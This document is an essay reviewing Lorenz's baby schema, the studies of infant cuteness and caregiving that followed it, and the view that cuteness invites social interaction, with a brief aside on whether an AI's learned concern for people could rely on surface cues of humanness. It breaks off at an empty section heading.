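# The baby schema: why infant-like features draw care to animals, cartoons and products, and whether an AI's concern for people could misfire in the same way

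## What Lorenz proposed and what the terms mean

The baby schema (German: *Kindchenschema*) is a set of infant-like features, among them a large head, a domed forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. Creatures and objects with these features tend to look cute, and according to the theory they prompt adults to give care. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed the idea in 1943. He was a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. On Lorenz's account, adults respond to the features themselves, so a puppy or a doll that has them should produce much the same feeling as a baby.

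Psychologists have since tested the idea with ratings of photographs, eye tracking and brain scans, and product designers have adopted it. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, report more than 100 scientific articles on the subject. They also find that later authors sometimes misreport what Lorenz wrote, so his original text is worth consulting.

### The 1943 list

Lorenz set out the features in a very long German paper, "The Innate Forms of Possible Experience". In Kawaguchi and Waller's translation there are seven:

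1. a relatively thick, large head
2. a braincase that dominates the face, with a domed forehead
3. large eyes, set below the middle of the skull
4. rather short, thick limbs with big hands and feet
5. a rounded body
6. a soft, elastic surface, like the fat layer of a healthy child
7. round, protruding cheeks

In 1950 Lorenz added clumsy movement to his original seven features, three of which concern the body. Most later studies have used still pictures of faces, usually seen from the front, which leave out both the body and movement.

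Lorenz's list does not include a small nose and mouth, though many modern definitions do. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, whose 2009 method of altering infant photographs became the standard one, credit both features to Lorenz's 1943 paper. The mistake is understandable, because the noses, muzzles and beaks on the "cute" side of Lorenz's accompanying drawing are smaller. But a researcher who shrinks the nose and mouth in a photograph and records higher cuteness ratings has learned something about faces while testing a later and narrower definition than Lorenz's.

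Lorenz's evidence was thin. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that he worked by eye, without measurements or systematic observation. Vicedo (2009), in *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks*, a history of Lorenz's reception in the United States, describes the two arguments in his paper. First, Lorenz reasoned that the feeling described by the German word *herzig*, which combines "sweet" and "cute", was so distinct that it must have an inborn mechanism behind it. Second, he told an anecdote about his daughter, who before her first birthday saw a doll and within seconds rushed to take it in her arms with a "motherly" expression.

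A single child, observed by a father who already believed the theory, is weak evidence, and any child that age could have learned from months of being held. The argument from feeling is no stronger, because people also have distinct feelings about their national anthem, which nobody thinks are inborn. Researchers still dispute how much of the response to babies is inborn.

### The drawing

The drawing is now better known than the list. It shows eight heads in profile, in two columns. The left column shows a child, a jerboa (a small hopping desert rodent), a Pekinese dog and a robin. The right column shows a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole. The columns naturally look like infants beside adults, and Vicedo describes them that way.

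Only the human pair fits that description. Kawaguchi and Waller stress that the caption distinguishes heads that people find lovable from related heads that do not arouse the parental drive. The jerboa and the robin are both adults, and Lorenz set each beside an adult of a related species or breed that people find less appealing.

Lorenz thought that young animals look cute only in proportion to "the number and effectiveness of the characteristics mentioned", not simply because they are young. People should therefore find a young animal with a long, narrow head fairly unappealing and an adult robin cute, even though the robin needs no care from anyone.

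### Two senses of one term

Researchers since Lorenz have used "baby schema" in two ways, and Kawaguchi and Waller argue that confusing the two makes it hard to draw general conclusions.

In the *category usage*, the term means infant stimuli as opposed to adult ones, so any infant face counts, whatever its proportions. Kawaguchi and Waller give the example of an attention experiment by Brosch and colleagues. Participants saw an infant face and an adult face together, then responded to a target that appeared on one side or the other. A faster response on the infant's side suggests that the infant face had already drawn their attention.

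In the *spectrum usage*, any face, including an adult's, can have more or less of the baby schema. Glocker and colleagues made "high" and "low" versions of infant photographs by altering the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth. They then asked people how cute each face was and how much they wanted to look after the child. Researchers call this stated wish caretaking motivation.

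The two usages can classify the same animal differently. Kawaguchi and Waller cite measurements by Borgi and colleagues of eye width as a fraction of face width. In humans the figure was 0.19 for infants and 0.17 for adults, as the theory predicts. In cats the difference was slightly reversed, at 0.15 for kittens and 0.16 for adults, and puppies did not differ from adult dogs. A kitten is a clear case of the baby schema in the category usage, but not by this one feature. A study that compares infants with adults therefore cannot show which feature caused a difference in people's responses, and a study of enlarged eyes cannot show that the young of a given species have them.

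### Releasers and supernormal stimuli

Lorenz built the theory on the *releaser*, a concept from work with birds and other animals. A releaser is a simple stimulus that sets off a particular behaviour. Archer and Monton (2010), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, add that the behaviour is specific and stereotyped, and that Lorenz extended the concept from animals to human nurturing. The *innate releasing mechanism* is the inborn process that responds to the releaser. Lorenz often compared the releaser to a key and the mechanism to a lock.

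The idea is attractive because it requires little understanding from the animal. A simple combination of stimuli can prompt a bird to feed a chick, even if the bird does not understand what a chick is or what feeding it will achieve. This works provided that the combination rarely occurs except where feeding is useful.

Vicedo retells Lorenz's observation that a Muscovy duck would "rescue" a mallard duckling from an experimenter's hands, then bite and kill it minutes later when it tried to mix with her own brood. Lorenz took this as proof that the care was automatic. If so, the rescue did not depend on any settled judgement that the duckling was hers to protect.

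Tinbergen's experiments with herring gull chicks are the classic demonstration. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A hungry chick pecks at the bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks cardboard heads that differed in one respect at a time and counted the pecks. The patch on the bill affected the count a good deal, and the colour of the head had little effect. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck then tried a thin red rod with three white bands near the end. It looks nothing like a gull to a human, but the chicks pecked at it more than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head.

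The rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of the releaser that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. The usual explanation is that natural selection could shape the chicks' response only to things they met. Wild chicks never met a striped rod, so nothing stopped them from responding to it more strongly. A cartoon character with eyes larger than any infant's might affect people in a similar way, but showing that would take evidence from people, not gulls.

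### The politics of the paper

Lorenz supported the Nazi regime and wrote the 1943 paper while serving as a military psychologist in occupied Poland. Rathkolb (2023), in *Konrad Lorenz und der Nationalsozialismus*, documents that he applied for party membership in June 1938 and worked for the party's Office of Racial Policy. In 1940 Lorenz called in print for a harsher elimination of the "ethically inferior". The University of Salzburg revoked his honorary doctorate in 2015 because of this record.

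Lorenz's 1943 paper also warns against the *Verhausschweinung* of civilised humanity, roughly its decline into domestic pigs, as Kaufmann (2018) notes in *Konrad Lorenz*. Lorenz believed that civilisation damages human instincts as domestication damages those of animals, and Kalikow (2020), in *Konrad Lorenz on human degeneration and social decline*, traces that belief through his whole career. He connected innate schemata to this belief in a 1940 passage, reproduced in *Which Image for Lorenz?*, that presents them as the only defence "healthy stock" has against degeneracy.

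Lorenz's politics don't make his claim about big eyes and round cheeks false. Anyone can test it with photographs and a rating scale, and people with no sympathy for his politics have done so. But his politics do bear on his claim that the response to babies is an inborn, uniform instinct that is liable to decay. Such instincts suited his political views, so his confidence in this claim shouldn't count as evidence for it.

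It may also have influenced Lorenz's view of people who dote on animals. The cultural theorist Joshua Paul Dale, interviewed for Discover's *Why Babies Are So Cute*, says Lorenz thought the cuteness of baby animals was a bad thing because it was a "misfiring" of an instinct to care only for one's own young. The word "misfiring" is useful even without Lorenz's disapproval.

### Cue, target and misfire

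Three terms make the idea precise enough to apply outside ethology. The *cue* is the feature that triggers a response, such as large eyes. The *target* is what the response is for, in evolution or in training, such as a dependent infant. A *misfire* is a mismatch between the two. It is a false positive when the cue is present without the target, as when someone feels tenderness toward a doll, and a false negative when a real baby gets less attention because it has few of the expected features.

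Whether a caring response is a misfire depends on what one takes its target to be. Tenderness towards a neighbour's baby is a misfire if the target is one's own offspring, as in Dale's account of Lorenz, but not if it is any human infant. Tenderness towards a puppy is a misfire either way. Other species differ in how broadly they give care. The psychologist Stephanie Preston, also in Discover, contrasts ewes, which nurse only their own lambs, with laboratory rats, which will look after other rats' pups. Preston argues that if a broad response had been harmful to humans, evolution would have narrowed it. That is a fair reply to Lorenz, although it shows at most that the broad response did too little harm for evolution to narrow it.

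A misfire is a response to something other than what the response evolved, or was trained, to pick out. Calling a response a misfire does not mean it is morally wrong. A person who takes in a stray kitten may have excellent reasons, since kittens can suffer.

How often a response misfires depends on the surroundings as well as on the detector. In an invented example, a detector fires on 98 per cent of babies and on 5 per cent of lookalikes, which include dolls, puppies, cartoon characters and anything else with some of the features. If the number of babies stays at 100 while the number of lookalikes grows, the detector misfires more often.

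| Babies | Lookalikes | Correct responses | False positives | Share of responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 98 | 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

In every row, the detector fires on 98 of 100 babies and on 5 per cent of lookalikes. If *h* is the rate at which it fires on babies, *f* the rate at which it fires on lookalikes and *r* the number of lookalikes per baby, the share of its responses that are correct is *h* / (*h* + *f* × *r*). With these figures, the share drops to one half at about 20 lookalikes per baby.

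Supernormal stimuli lower the share of correct responses further, because they raise *f* as well as *r*. If manufacturers learned to make lookalikes that set off the detector 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 of them would produce 600 false positives, and the share in the second row would fall from 66 per cent to 14 per cent.

The response could have evolved for babies even if only a low share of the things that trigger it are babies. If neglecting a baby does a thousand times as much harm as fussing over a doll, a detector that catches 98 babies is still worth having when it also produces 500 false positives. Similarly, people are very quick to notice sudden movement, probably because some moving things were once predators, and that explanation can still be right even though nearly all moving things are harmless today. The share of correct responses measures how far one can trust the response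 as a sign that a baby is there, and it can fall sharply while the response itself stays the same.

Lorenz thought the human response to infant-like features was an urge to give care, released by an inborn mechanism. Critics have questioned both parts of that description.

The other is whether concern for people that an AI system learns from human data could depend on cues in a similar way. In that data, persons nearly always come with faces, smiles or fluent speech. These are surface cues of humanness, meaning features that usually accompany persons but can occur without them. As long as persons and cues appear together, a system that responds to the cues will behave like one that responds to the persons. The two systems would behave differently toward a smiling mannequin or a person who cannot speak.

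## The view that infant features trigger caregiving

The case for Lorenz's view starts from the helplessness of human babies, who can't find food or escape danger and so live only if somebody looks after them. Kawaguchi and Waller cite an estimate that, at points between 500 BC and AD 1950, about a quarter of infants died in their first year. When so many died, a small difference in care could decide which children lived, so natural selection would favour whatever made adults care for them.

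Caring for one child also takes food and time that an adult can't give to another. Adults therefore do best if they respond quickly to babies and ignore most other things. The features on Lorenz's list could let them do both, because nearly every baby has them and, before people made dolls, few other things in daily life did. Adults who felt an urge to help when they saw those features would have raised more surviving children, some of whom would have inherited the urge.

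This explains parents better than it explains the many people who coo over a stranger's baby. To account for the wider response, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, cite the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's hypothesis that human ancestors were cooperative breeders, with older women, older children and others sharing the work of raising the young. In such groups, responding to any infant, related or not, could help the group's children survive. Consistent with this account, Senese, De Falco and colleagues (2013), in *Human Infant Faces Provoke Implicit Positive Affective Responses in Parents and Non-Parents*, found positive reactions in both groups using an indirect measure that did not ask for opinions.

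However, parents and children have partly different interests. A child benefits from getting as much care as possible, but a parent leaves more descendants by dividing care among all their children, including future ones. Kawaguchi and Waller infer that infants evolve ways to draw investment and that parents look for signs of where to invest. The evolutionary argument therefore has two versions, with different predictions for weak babies. If infant features simply trigger care, every baby that has them should get it. If adults also judge a baby's prospects from its face, a frail baby may get less care than a sturdy one, although it needs more.

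### Changing one baby's face

Earlier researchers had mostly used simplified drawings or compared photographs of different babies, who also differ in hair, eye colour and symmetry. Glocker and colleagues avoided both problems by making several versions of the same baby's photograph.

They began with 60 colour photographs of white infants with neutral expressions and measured the 40 infants who were between 7 and 13 months old. They scaled every head to 500 pixels from crown to chin, then recorded the width of the face and five proportions. Each measurement was converted to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the 40 infants. A small nose or mouth counts as more babyish, so they reversed the sign of the z-scores for those features. A baby's overall score is the mean of its six z-scores.

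The table shows how this works for an invented baby, using the averages and standard deviations (SD) that Glocker and colleagues report. Scores are in brackets.

| Measure | Average of the 40 infants | Low version | Unaltered | High version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face width in pixels | 317.4 (SD 14.0) | 302 (−1.1) | 331 (+1.0) | 331 (+1.0) |
| Forehead length as % of face length | 130.8 (SD 10.8) | 118.3 (−1.2) | 122.2 (−0.8) | 141.5 (+1.0) |
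| Eye width as % of face width | 18.5 (SD 0.9) | 17.5 (−1.1) | 19.0 (+0.6) | 19.3 (+0.9) |
| Nose length as % of head length | 14.8 (SD 0.9) | 15.8 (−1.1) | 15.2 (−0.4) | 13.8 (+1.1) |
| Nose width as % of face width | 24.3 (SD 1.6) | 26.2 (−1.2) | 25.4 (−0.7) | 22.7 (+1.0) |
| Mouth width as % of face width | 28.4 (SD 2.1) | 30.8 (−1.1) | 28.4 (0.0) | 26.3 (+1.0) |
| Overall score | 0 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

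The unaltered baby's eyes are each 63 pixels wide on a face 331 pixels wide, or 19.0 per cent. That is 0.5 points above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.9 gives a score of +0.6. The nose is 84 pixels wide, or 25.4 per cent, which is 0.7 standard deviations above average. Because a wide nose is less babyish, it scores −0.7. Real infants often combine babyish and less babyish features like this, and here the two scores almost cancel out.

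To make the high version, an editor raises the forehead with morphing software and rescales the head to 500 pixels. This baby's face is already wide, so its width can stay as it is. The editor then enlarges the eyes slightly and shrinks the nose and mouth. For the low version, the editor narrows the face to 302 pixels and the nose to 79. The nose still takes up more of the face than it did in the original, because the face has narrowed proportionally more.

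Glocker and colleagues kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average, so the faces still looked normal and none was a supernormal stimulus like Tinbergen's striped rod. They also corrected side effects of the editing, such as shifts in eye position and skin colour. They applied the whole procedure to photographs of seventeen infants, producing 51 pictures with average scores of −1.1, 0 and 1.0.

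### What the students said

Glocker and colleagues recruited 122 undergraduates and showed them faces for four seconds each. One group rated cuteness and the other rated caretaking motivation, both from 1 to 5. After exclusions, mostly for drug use or psychiatric medication, 62 students remained in the cuteness group and 44 in the caretaking group.

In both groups, the high versions got higher ratings than the unaltered faces, which got higher ratings than the low versions. Glocker and colleagues report no effect sizes, but partial eta squared can be calculated from their *F* statistics. It is the variance that an effect explains, divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It equals *F* × *df*₁ / (*F* × *df*₁ + *df*₂), where *df*₁ and *df*₂ are the degrees of freedom. The result is 0.82 for cuteness (*F*(2, 59) = 137.3) and 0.66 for caretaking motivation (*F*(2, 41)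 = 40.0).

Psychologists usually call 0.14 large, so these effects are very large. That is partly because every student rated all three versions of every baby, which removes differences between generous and grudging raters from the calculation. A value of 0.82 means that students agreed very consistently about which version was cuter, not that facial proportions explain 82 per cent of why people find babies cute.

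Men and women gave similar cuteness ratings but differed in their wish to give care. The next table shows the average difference between two versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across students. This ratio was calculated from the published *t* values.

| Caretaking motivation | 25 women | 19 men |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered compared with low | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| High compared with low | 1.4 | 1.1 |
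| High compared with unaltered | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Men were less willing to look after babies with narrow faces and small eyes (the low versions), but exaggerating the babyish features of an ordinary face barely increased their willingness.

Mothers responded similarly. In *Mothers' neural responses to infant faces*, Endendijk, Spencer and colleagues (2018) showed 33 mothers nine infants, each in three versions made by much the same method. On a scale from 0 to 9, the high, normal and low versions averaged 5.81, 5.82 and 4.75 for cuteness, and 5.79, 5.88 and 5.07 for willingness to give care. The effects were again large by the usual standard, with partial eta squared at 0.75 for cuteness and 0.63 for willingness. Even so, the low versions were plainly babies despite their unusually narrow faces, and mothers were about 86 per cent as willing to look after them as the normal ones.

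A clear strength of the student experiment is that different people rated cuteness and caretaking, so nobody could give a high caretaking rating merely to match their own cuteness rating. Its main weakness is that Glocker and colleagues told students they would see each infant in several versions. This invited them to compare the versions, which real parents never get to do. The editing also left out the forehead's curve and the chubby cheeks, because the researchers had no good way to measure them from photographs. Lorenz thought a child's head would lose much of its appeal without such cheeks.

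### Whether babies catch the eye

To protect helpless infants, a caregiving mechanism should work before the adult has had time to think. Brosch, Sander and Scherer tested this in 2007 with a dot-probe task, reported in *That Baby Caught My Eye... Attention Capture by Infant Faces*. An infant face and an adult face appeared together for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move from one to the other, before a small dot replaced one of them.

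Participants located the dot faster when it replaced the baby than when it replaced the adult, but only on the left, where they took 480 milliseconds rather than 498. On the right, they took 498 milliseconds in both cases. In comparison trials, which showed two adults, they took 497 milliseconds on the left, so the baby sped people up when the dot replaced it and hardly slowed them down when the dot replaced the adult. This suggests the baby's face attracted attention at the outset. If people had just found it hard to look away, they should have been slower whenever the dot appeared on the side opposite the baby.

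The 18-millisecond advantage is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. Brosch and colleagues made six planned comparisons, testing the left and right sides separately for humans, cats and dogs, and only this one reached significance, at *p* = 0.028. If there were no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 16 per cent of the time. They had a reason to look at the left side, since the right half of the brain receives what appears there and plays a large part in recognising faces. But *Behavioral and physiological attention biases to positive emotional stimuli* reports the same kind of capture on the right. Kawaguchi and Waller also place Brosch's effect on the right, contrary to the original figures, though they cite several other studies that found a bias towards infant faces. The bias towards infant faces is therefore better supported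 than any claim about which side of the brain produces it.

Brosch and colleagues also found that people responded faster after baby photographs that other people had rated as more arousing. The correlation was strong (−0.85), but it was based on only seven photographs, after they removed an outlier.

### Mothers and nurses

Ratings and reaction times matter to Lorenz's theory only if they are related to how adults treat real children. The best-known evidence on this comes from Langlois, Casey and colleagues (1995), in *Infant attractiveness predicts maternal behaviors and attitudes*. They wanted to test the common belief that all babies look beautiful to their parents. They quote Queen Victoria, a mother of nine, who thought an ugly baby "a very nasty object". They watched 144 mothers feed and play with their firstborn babies in hospital, and 115 mothers when the babies were three months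 old.

Mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful. Mothers of less attractive infants were more likely to pay attention to other people instead of the baby, and had more negative attitudes towards the baby, although attitudes differed less than behaviour did. This evidence is important because it shows how mothers treated their own children. But the less attractive babies also received more routine caregiving, such as feeding and changing, on which survival most directly depends. If infant features triggered care in general, we would expect the more attractive babies to have received more of this care too.

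Badr and Abdallah (2001), in *Physical attractiveness of premature infants affects outcome at discharge from the NICU*, found that premature infants whom nurses rated as more attractive gained more weight and had shorter stays in neonatal intensive care. Badr and Abdallah suggest that this is "presumably because they receive more nurturing".

Good health could produce both the high rating and the early discharge, even if all the babies received identical care. A premature baby who is recovering well will probably fill out and have better colour, and so look more attractive to the nurse who sees it every day. To rule this out, researchers would need to record how much nurses held and fed each baby, and to rate its appearance from a photograph taken before the babies' progress diverged.

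In *Premature Infant Attractiveness and Temperament in the Prediction of Maternal Sensitivity*, Shiflett (1994) filmed 29 mothers with their premature babies and had other women rate the babies' attractiveness, so a mother's fondness for her own baby couldn't have inflated the ratings. Those ratings predicted how sensitively the mothers behaved. The raters found babies whose heads had changed shape after premature birth the least attractive, which fits Lorenz's emphasis on the head. The sample is very small, though, and a baby's appearance may still have reflected its health.

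A child's behaviour is another possible explanation. *Attractiveness in young children* reports that, among 50 observed children aged one to three, the girls whom students rated as more attractive also tried to communicate more often. Adults may respond warmly to a child who keeps trying to talk to them, whatever the child looks like. Kawaguchi and Waller also mention a finding that physically abused children have older-looking facial proportions than other children of the same age. This fits Lorenz's theory, but the comparison can't show that the children's faces played any part in the abuse.

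All of these studies measured attractiveness or general appearance and did not alter the features on Lorenz's list. The experiment with altered photographs shows that those features change what people say, and the observations of mothers suggest that a baby's looks are associated with how adults treat it. Nobody in either group of studies altered the features and then measured how adults cared for a real baby, which would be unethical.

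### Big eyes and whole faces

Lorenz thought a creature's appeal grows with the number and strength of its infant features, which suggests that each feature contributes separately. Glocker and colleagues changed six measurements together, so their results can't show whether large eyes would add to a creature's appeal without a high forehead.

In *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2022) enlarged or shrank only the eyes, by 15 per cent, in photographs of five infants and five adults. They then asked 24 students which of two pictures of the same person was cuter. Shrinking the eyes made infants look less cute. In their summary, they also claim that faces with enlarged eyes were cuter than unaltered ones, but their tests don't support this. For infants, the difference between enlarged and unaltered eyes was not significant in this experiment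 (*p* = 0.215) or in a second one that used ratings (*p* = 1.00).

In the first of five experiments in *"Parental" responses to human infants (and puppy dogs)*, Woo and Schaller (2020) instead showed American adults photographs of babies with a black rectangle over the eyes, nose or mouth. The adults rated the babies' cuteness at an average of 8.12 out of 10 when the eyes were visible and 7.65 when they were covered. The eyes matter more than the nose or mouth, though the gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Later experiments showed that eye contact was not the reason.

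Kawaguchi and Waller doubt that features act separately. They point to several studies in which eye size alone correlated weakly with cuteness, and to the suggestion that cuteness depends partly on how the features fit together. Almanza-Sepúlveda, Dudin and colleagues, in *Exploring the morphological and emotional correlates of infant cuteness*, therefore started from the whole face. They marked 206 points on each of 72 infant photographs and used ratings to identify which overall shapes people found cute. Kawaguchi and Waller report that the cuter babies had wider foreheads, smaller chins, round and chubby features, and big smiles. Lorenz didn't list smiles. In Yao's experiment, too, expression affected the cuteness of infants far more than eye size did, with an effect size of 0.85 for expression and 0.43 for eye size.

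However, Yao and colleagues cite an experiment in which turning faces upside down did not affect cuteness judgements. Inversion usually makes it harder for people to take in a face as a whole, so this result suggests that they can judge cuteness from separate features.

The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. In Glocker's sample, the average eye width was 18.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9, or about 5 per cent of the average. A change of 15 per cent is roughly three standard deviations, more than Glocker and colleagues allowed for any feature. Babies' eyes vary so little in relative size that the correlation with cuteness would probably be weak even if a very large change had a clear effect. Shrinking the eyes that much may also make a baby look slightly wrong, which would lower its rating for a different reason.

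In Yao's study, eyes about three standard deviations larger than normal did not reliably make a photographed infant cuter. Together with the ratings by mothers and by male students, this result suggests that people lower their ratings for faces that lack infant features more reliably than they raise them for faces with exaggerated ones. The main exceptions are the students' cuteness ratings and the women's wish to give care, which both rose for Glocker's high versions.

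### Cuteness as a sign of health

Round cheeks and a wide face are also signs that a baby has had enough to eat, so adults might be responding to apparent health, with the baby schema as a by-product. In *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species*, people gave lower cuteness ratings to infants they thought were ill more often. Kawaguchi and Waller add that adults can disfavour infant faces with signs of low weight, disorder or premature birth.

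Body weight can help separate the two explanations, because beyond a certain point a fatter face looks both rounder and less healthy. Volk and Quinsey (2006), in *Cues of High and Low Body Weight Negatively Influence Adults' Perceptions*, edited infants' and children's faces to suggest abnormally high or low weight. Both changes lowered ratings of health and cuteness and made adults less inclined to choose the child in a hypothetical adoption, with a larger drop for high weight. If rounder faces were always cuter, the heavier faces should have been rated cuter, so adults also seem to judge whether a face looks normal or healthy.

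Health may not explain the whole effect. Glocker and colleagues list earlier studies in which people also rated cute infants as more likeable, friendly and competent. If a cute face improves people's opinion of a baby in every respect, they will think it healthier too, so the correlation is weak evidence of which judgement comes first. Some of the features altered in the photographs, such as a slightly narrower mouth, also have no obvious connection with health. Glocker's students didn't rate the babies' health, so their answers can't show whether it explains the effect. Researchers could test this by asking a third group to rate the health of the same 51 pictures, then checking whether the effect on caretaking remains among versions that look equally healthy.

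The health explanation may correct the evolutionary argument rather than compete with it. A parent with limited food might well have left more descendants by favouring the child more likely to live. In that case the response targets dependent infants who are likely to survive, a narrower group than Lorenz had in mind. It would also fail some of the infants who most need help. A premature baby with a misshapen head depends entirely on adults, yet by Shiflett's evidence it is among the least likely to appeal to them.

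### From a wish to care to actual care

Much of the case depends on people saying they would like to look after a baby in a photograph. Endendijk and colleagues tested whether such statements predict how mothers treat their own children. Mothers looked at a picture book with their child, aged between two and six, and an observer scored how sensitively they responded and how far they let the child explore without interference. Willingness to care for the photographed infants predicted neither score. Its correlation with sensitivity was −0.18 for the versions of the photographs with high baby schema.

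With only 33 mothers, that figure is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.49 and 0.17. A strong positive link in this setting is unlikely, but a weak one remains possible. Endendijk and colleagues suggest they might have missed it because a calm session with a picture book doesn't require a mother to protect or comfort her child, and sensitivity varies most visibly when a child is upset. They also suggest that mothers may respond to all babies at a level that cuteness ratings don't capture.

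The defenders' best reply builds on that last suggestion. They can argue that ratings measure the wrong thing, because a person can notice that one baby is cuter than another without finding the sight of it rewarding. *Reported maternal tendencies predict reward value infant facial cuteness* (Hahn, 2015) found that women who described themselves as more maternal found cute infant faces more rewarding. According to Endendijk and colleagues, these women were no better at detecting differences in cuteness. This would explain why the ratings failed to predict parenting, but Hahn's measure of maternal tendencies was also self-reported, so it doesn't show how the women actually care for children.

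Automatic reactions to infant faces haven't predicted better care either. In *Differential caregiving behaviors elicited by infant attractiveness*, 87 adults looked at infant faces while electrodes recorded the muscles involved in frowning and disgust, and later cared for two infant simulators, one attractive and one unattractive. Unattractive faces produced more of these muscle movements. People's openly stated biases predicted how well they cared for the simulators, but the muscle movements did not. Among Endendijk's mothers, those with stronger early brain responses to infant faces described themselves as more caring but behaved no better with their children, and stronger later responses were associated with more intrusive behaviour.

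A defender can still say that Lorenz's theory is about the difference between babies and everything else. Even the least cute baby would then have enough of the features to trigger the response, and small differences among babies would be a poor test of the theory. This would fit the routine care that the less attractive infants in Langlois's study received. But this defence gives up the graded response that Lorenz described, and it loses much of the support that altered photographs seemed to provide, since those photographs compare babies only with other babies. It also doesn't easily explain Woo and Schaller's first experiment, in which covering a baby's eyes made it look less cute, yet people felt almost the same need to protect it (8.08 out of 10, compared with 8.17).

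## The view that cuteness invites company, not only care

Woo and Schaller's result fits poorly with the view that cuteness exists to make adults protective. In 2011 the psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt proposed instead that cuteness makes people want to interact with a baby, for instance by talking to it or playing with it. In *The construct of cuteness* (2023), Golonka, Jones and colleagues divide research on reactions to cute things between a traditional view, in which cuteness evokes parental instincts, and a modern one, in which it evokes social behaviour.

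### From wanting to play to wanting to help

Sherman and Haidt accepted that cute babies get care, but doubted that the sight of one triggers it directly. *The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues, 2012) summarises the alternative, in which cuteness first makes people feel friendly and sociable. People who want to interact with a creature start to think about what it wants and feels, which psychologists call mentalizing. This sometimes leads them to look after it as well.

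In "Cuteness and Disgust: The Humanizing and Dehumanizing Effects of Emotion", Sherman and Haidt argued that cuteness leads people to treat something as more human, while disgust leads them to treat it as less human.

Natural selection could have favoured such a response because children need company as well as food and protection. They learn to talk and get on with others from people who spend time with them. One suggestion in Discover is that cuteness encourages adults to help socialise children who are not their own. *The interaction engine*, a paper on the origins of language, goes much further, suggesting that selection for cuteness could have driven "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking. That is speculation about the distant past, and the case for Sherman and Haidt's view doesn't depend on it.

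This view affects what counts as a misfire. If the target of the cuteness response is anyone who will interact and play, a puppy fits fairly well and is no longer a false positive, but a doll still is one because it can't play.

### Which babies look cutest

The two views differ most over the babies who need the most help. If cuteness evolved to get help to those who need it, newborns should be the cutest babies, and a crying baby should look cuter than a contented one. *Too Cute for Words* (Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues, 2019) summarises the evidence that Sherman and Haidt cited against both predictions. People rated babies at their most vulnerable as less cute than babies of 6 to 10 months, and crying babies as less cute than smiling ones. Older babies are more sociable and a smile is a social signal, so Sherman and Haidt concluded that cuteness draws people towards sociable babies.

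Other findings fit this conclusion, including the large effect of expression in Yao's experiment. *Beyond the baby schema* (Ohashi and Nittono, 2026) cites studies in which a child's personality, or what the child said, affected how cute the child seemed, which head measurements wouldn't have predicted.

One reply from defenders of the caregiving view is that Lorenz tied cuteness to particular features, not to need. Many newborns have puffy eyes, heads squeezed out of shape by birth, and cheeks that aren't yet round. They may look less cute because they have fewer of the features on his list. Glocker's experiment can't settle this, because the babies in it were all at least seven months old.

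A second reply is that adults judge a baby's prospects. An eight-month-old had survived much of the danger of the first year, so its prospects were better than a newborn's. On this account, too, cuteness should peak some time after birth, even if its only function is to direct care.

The third reply is that a crying baby doesn't also need to look cute, because most adults find crying unpleasant and try to stop it. This is plausible, but if crying brings adults in an emergency, cuteness must have its effect when the baby is calm, presumably by keeping adults nearby and well disposed. That is close to what Sherman and Haidt proposed.

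### Being moved by kittens

Steinnes and colleagues propose that the emotion cute things produce is *kama muta*, Sanskrit for "moved by love". In their theory, people feel it when a close, sharing relationship suddenly intensifies, whether they are part of the relationship or only watching. English speakers describe the feeling as being moved or touched, and it may come with a warm chest, goosebumps or tears.

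In the first of two experiments, 217 people, nearly all American or Norwegian, watched one video of a very cute animal, such as a rabbit or kitten, and one of a barely cute animal, such as an anglerfish or octopus. They rated how moved they felt on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.07 for the cute animals and 0.49 for the others. So even the cute videos didn't move people very much. The comparison is also loose, because a rabbit differs from an anglerfish in fur, familiarity and much else besides cuteness.

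The second experiment was better controlled. Steinnes and colleagues paired videos of the same dogs or cats in the same setting. In one video of each pair, the animals cuddled, licked or fed each other, or had affectionate contact with a person. In the other, they interacted little or not at all. The table shows the average ratings from 139 people, most of them Norwegian. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

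| Rating from 0 to 6 | Affectionate | Little or no interaction | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuteness | 4.90 | 4.08 | 0.73 |
| Feeling moved, touched or heart-warmed | 2.31 | 1.60 | 0.44 |
| Wish for closer relationships | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| "Seemed human to me" | 2.55 | 2.21 | 0.18 |

The animals were the same in both versions, so their infant features can't explain why people found them cuter when they were affectionate. This is good evidence that cuteness depends partly on behaviour.

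The experiment is weaker evidence that cuteness makes people treat a creature as having a mind. The effect on how human the animals seemed was small, and Steinnes and colleagues measured it with a single question. People who found the animals cuter were only slightly more likely to say they seemed human, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.20 in the two conditions. Seeming human was related much more strongly to affection. Its correlation with how much sudden closeness people saw in the video was about 0.5. An animal can also have feelings without seeming human, so the question may not have measured what Sherman and Haidt meant.

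### Touch, sound and smell

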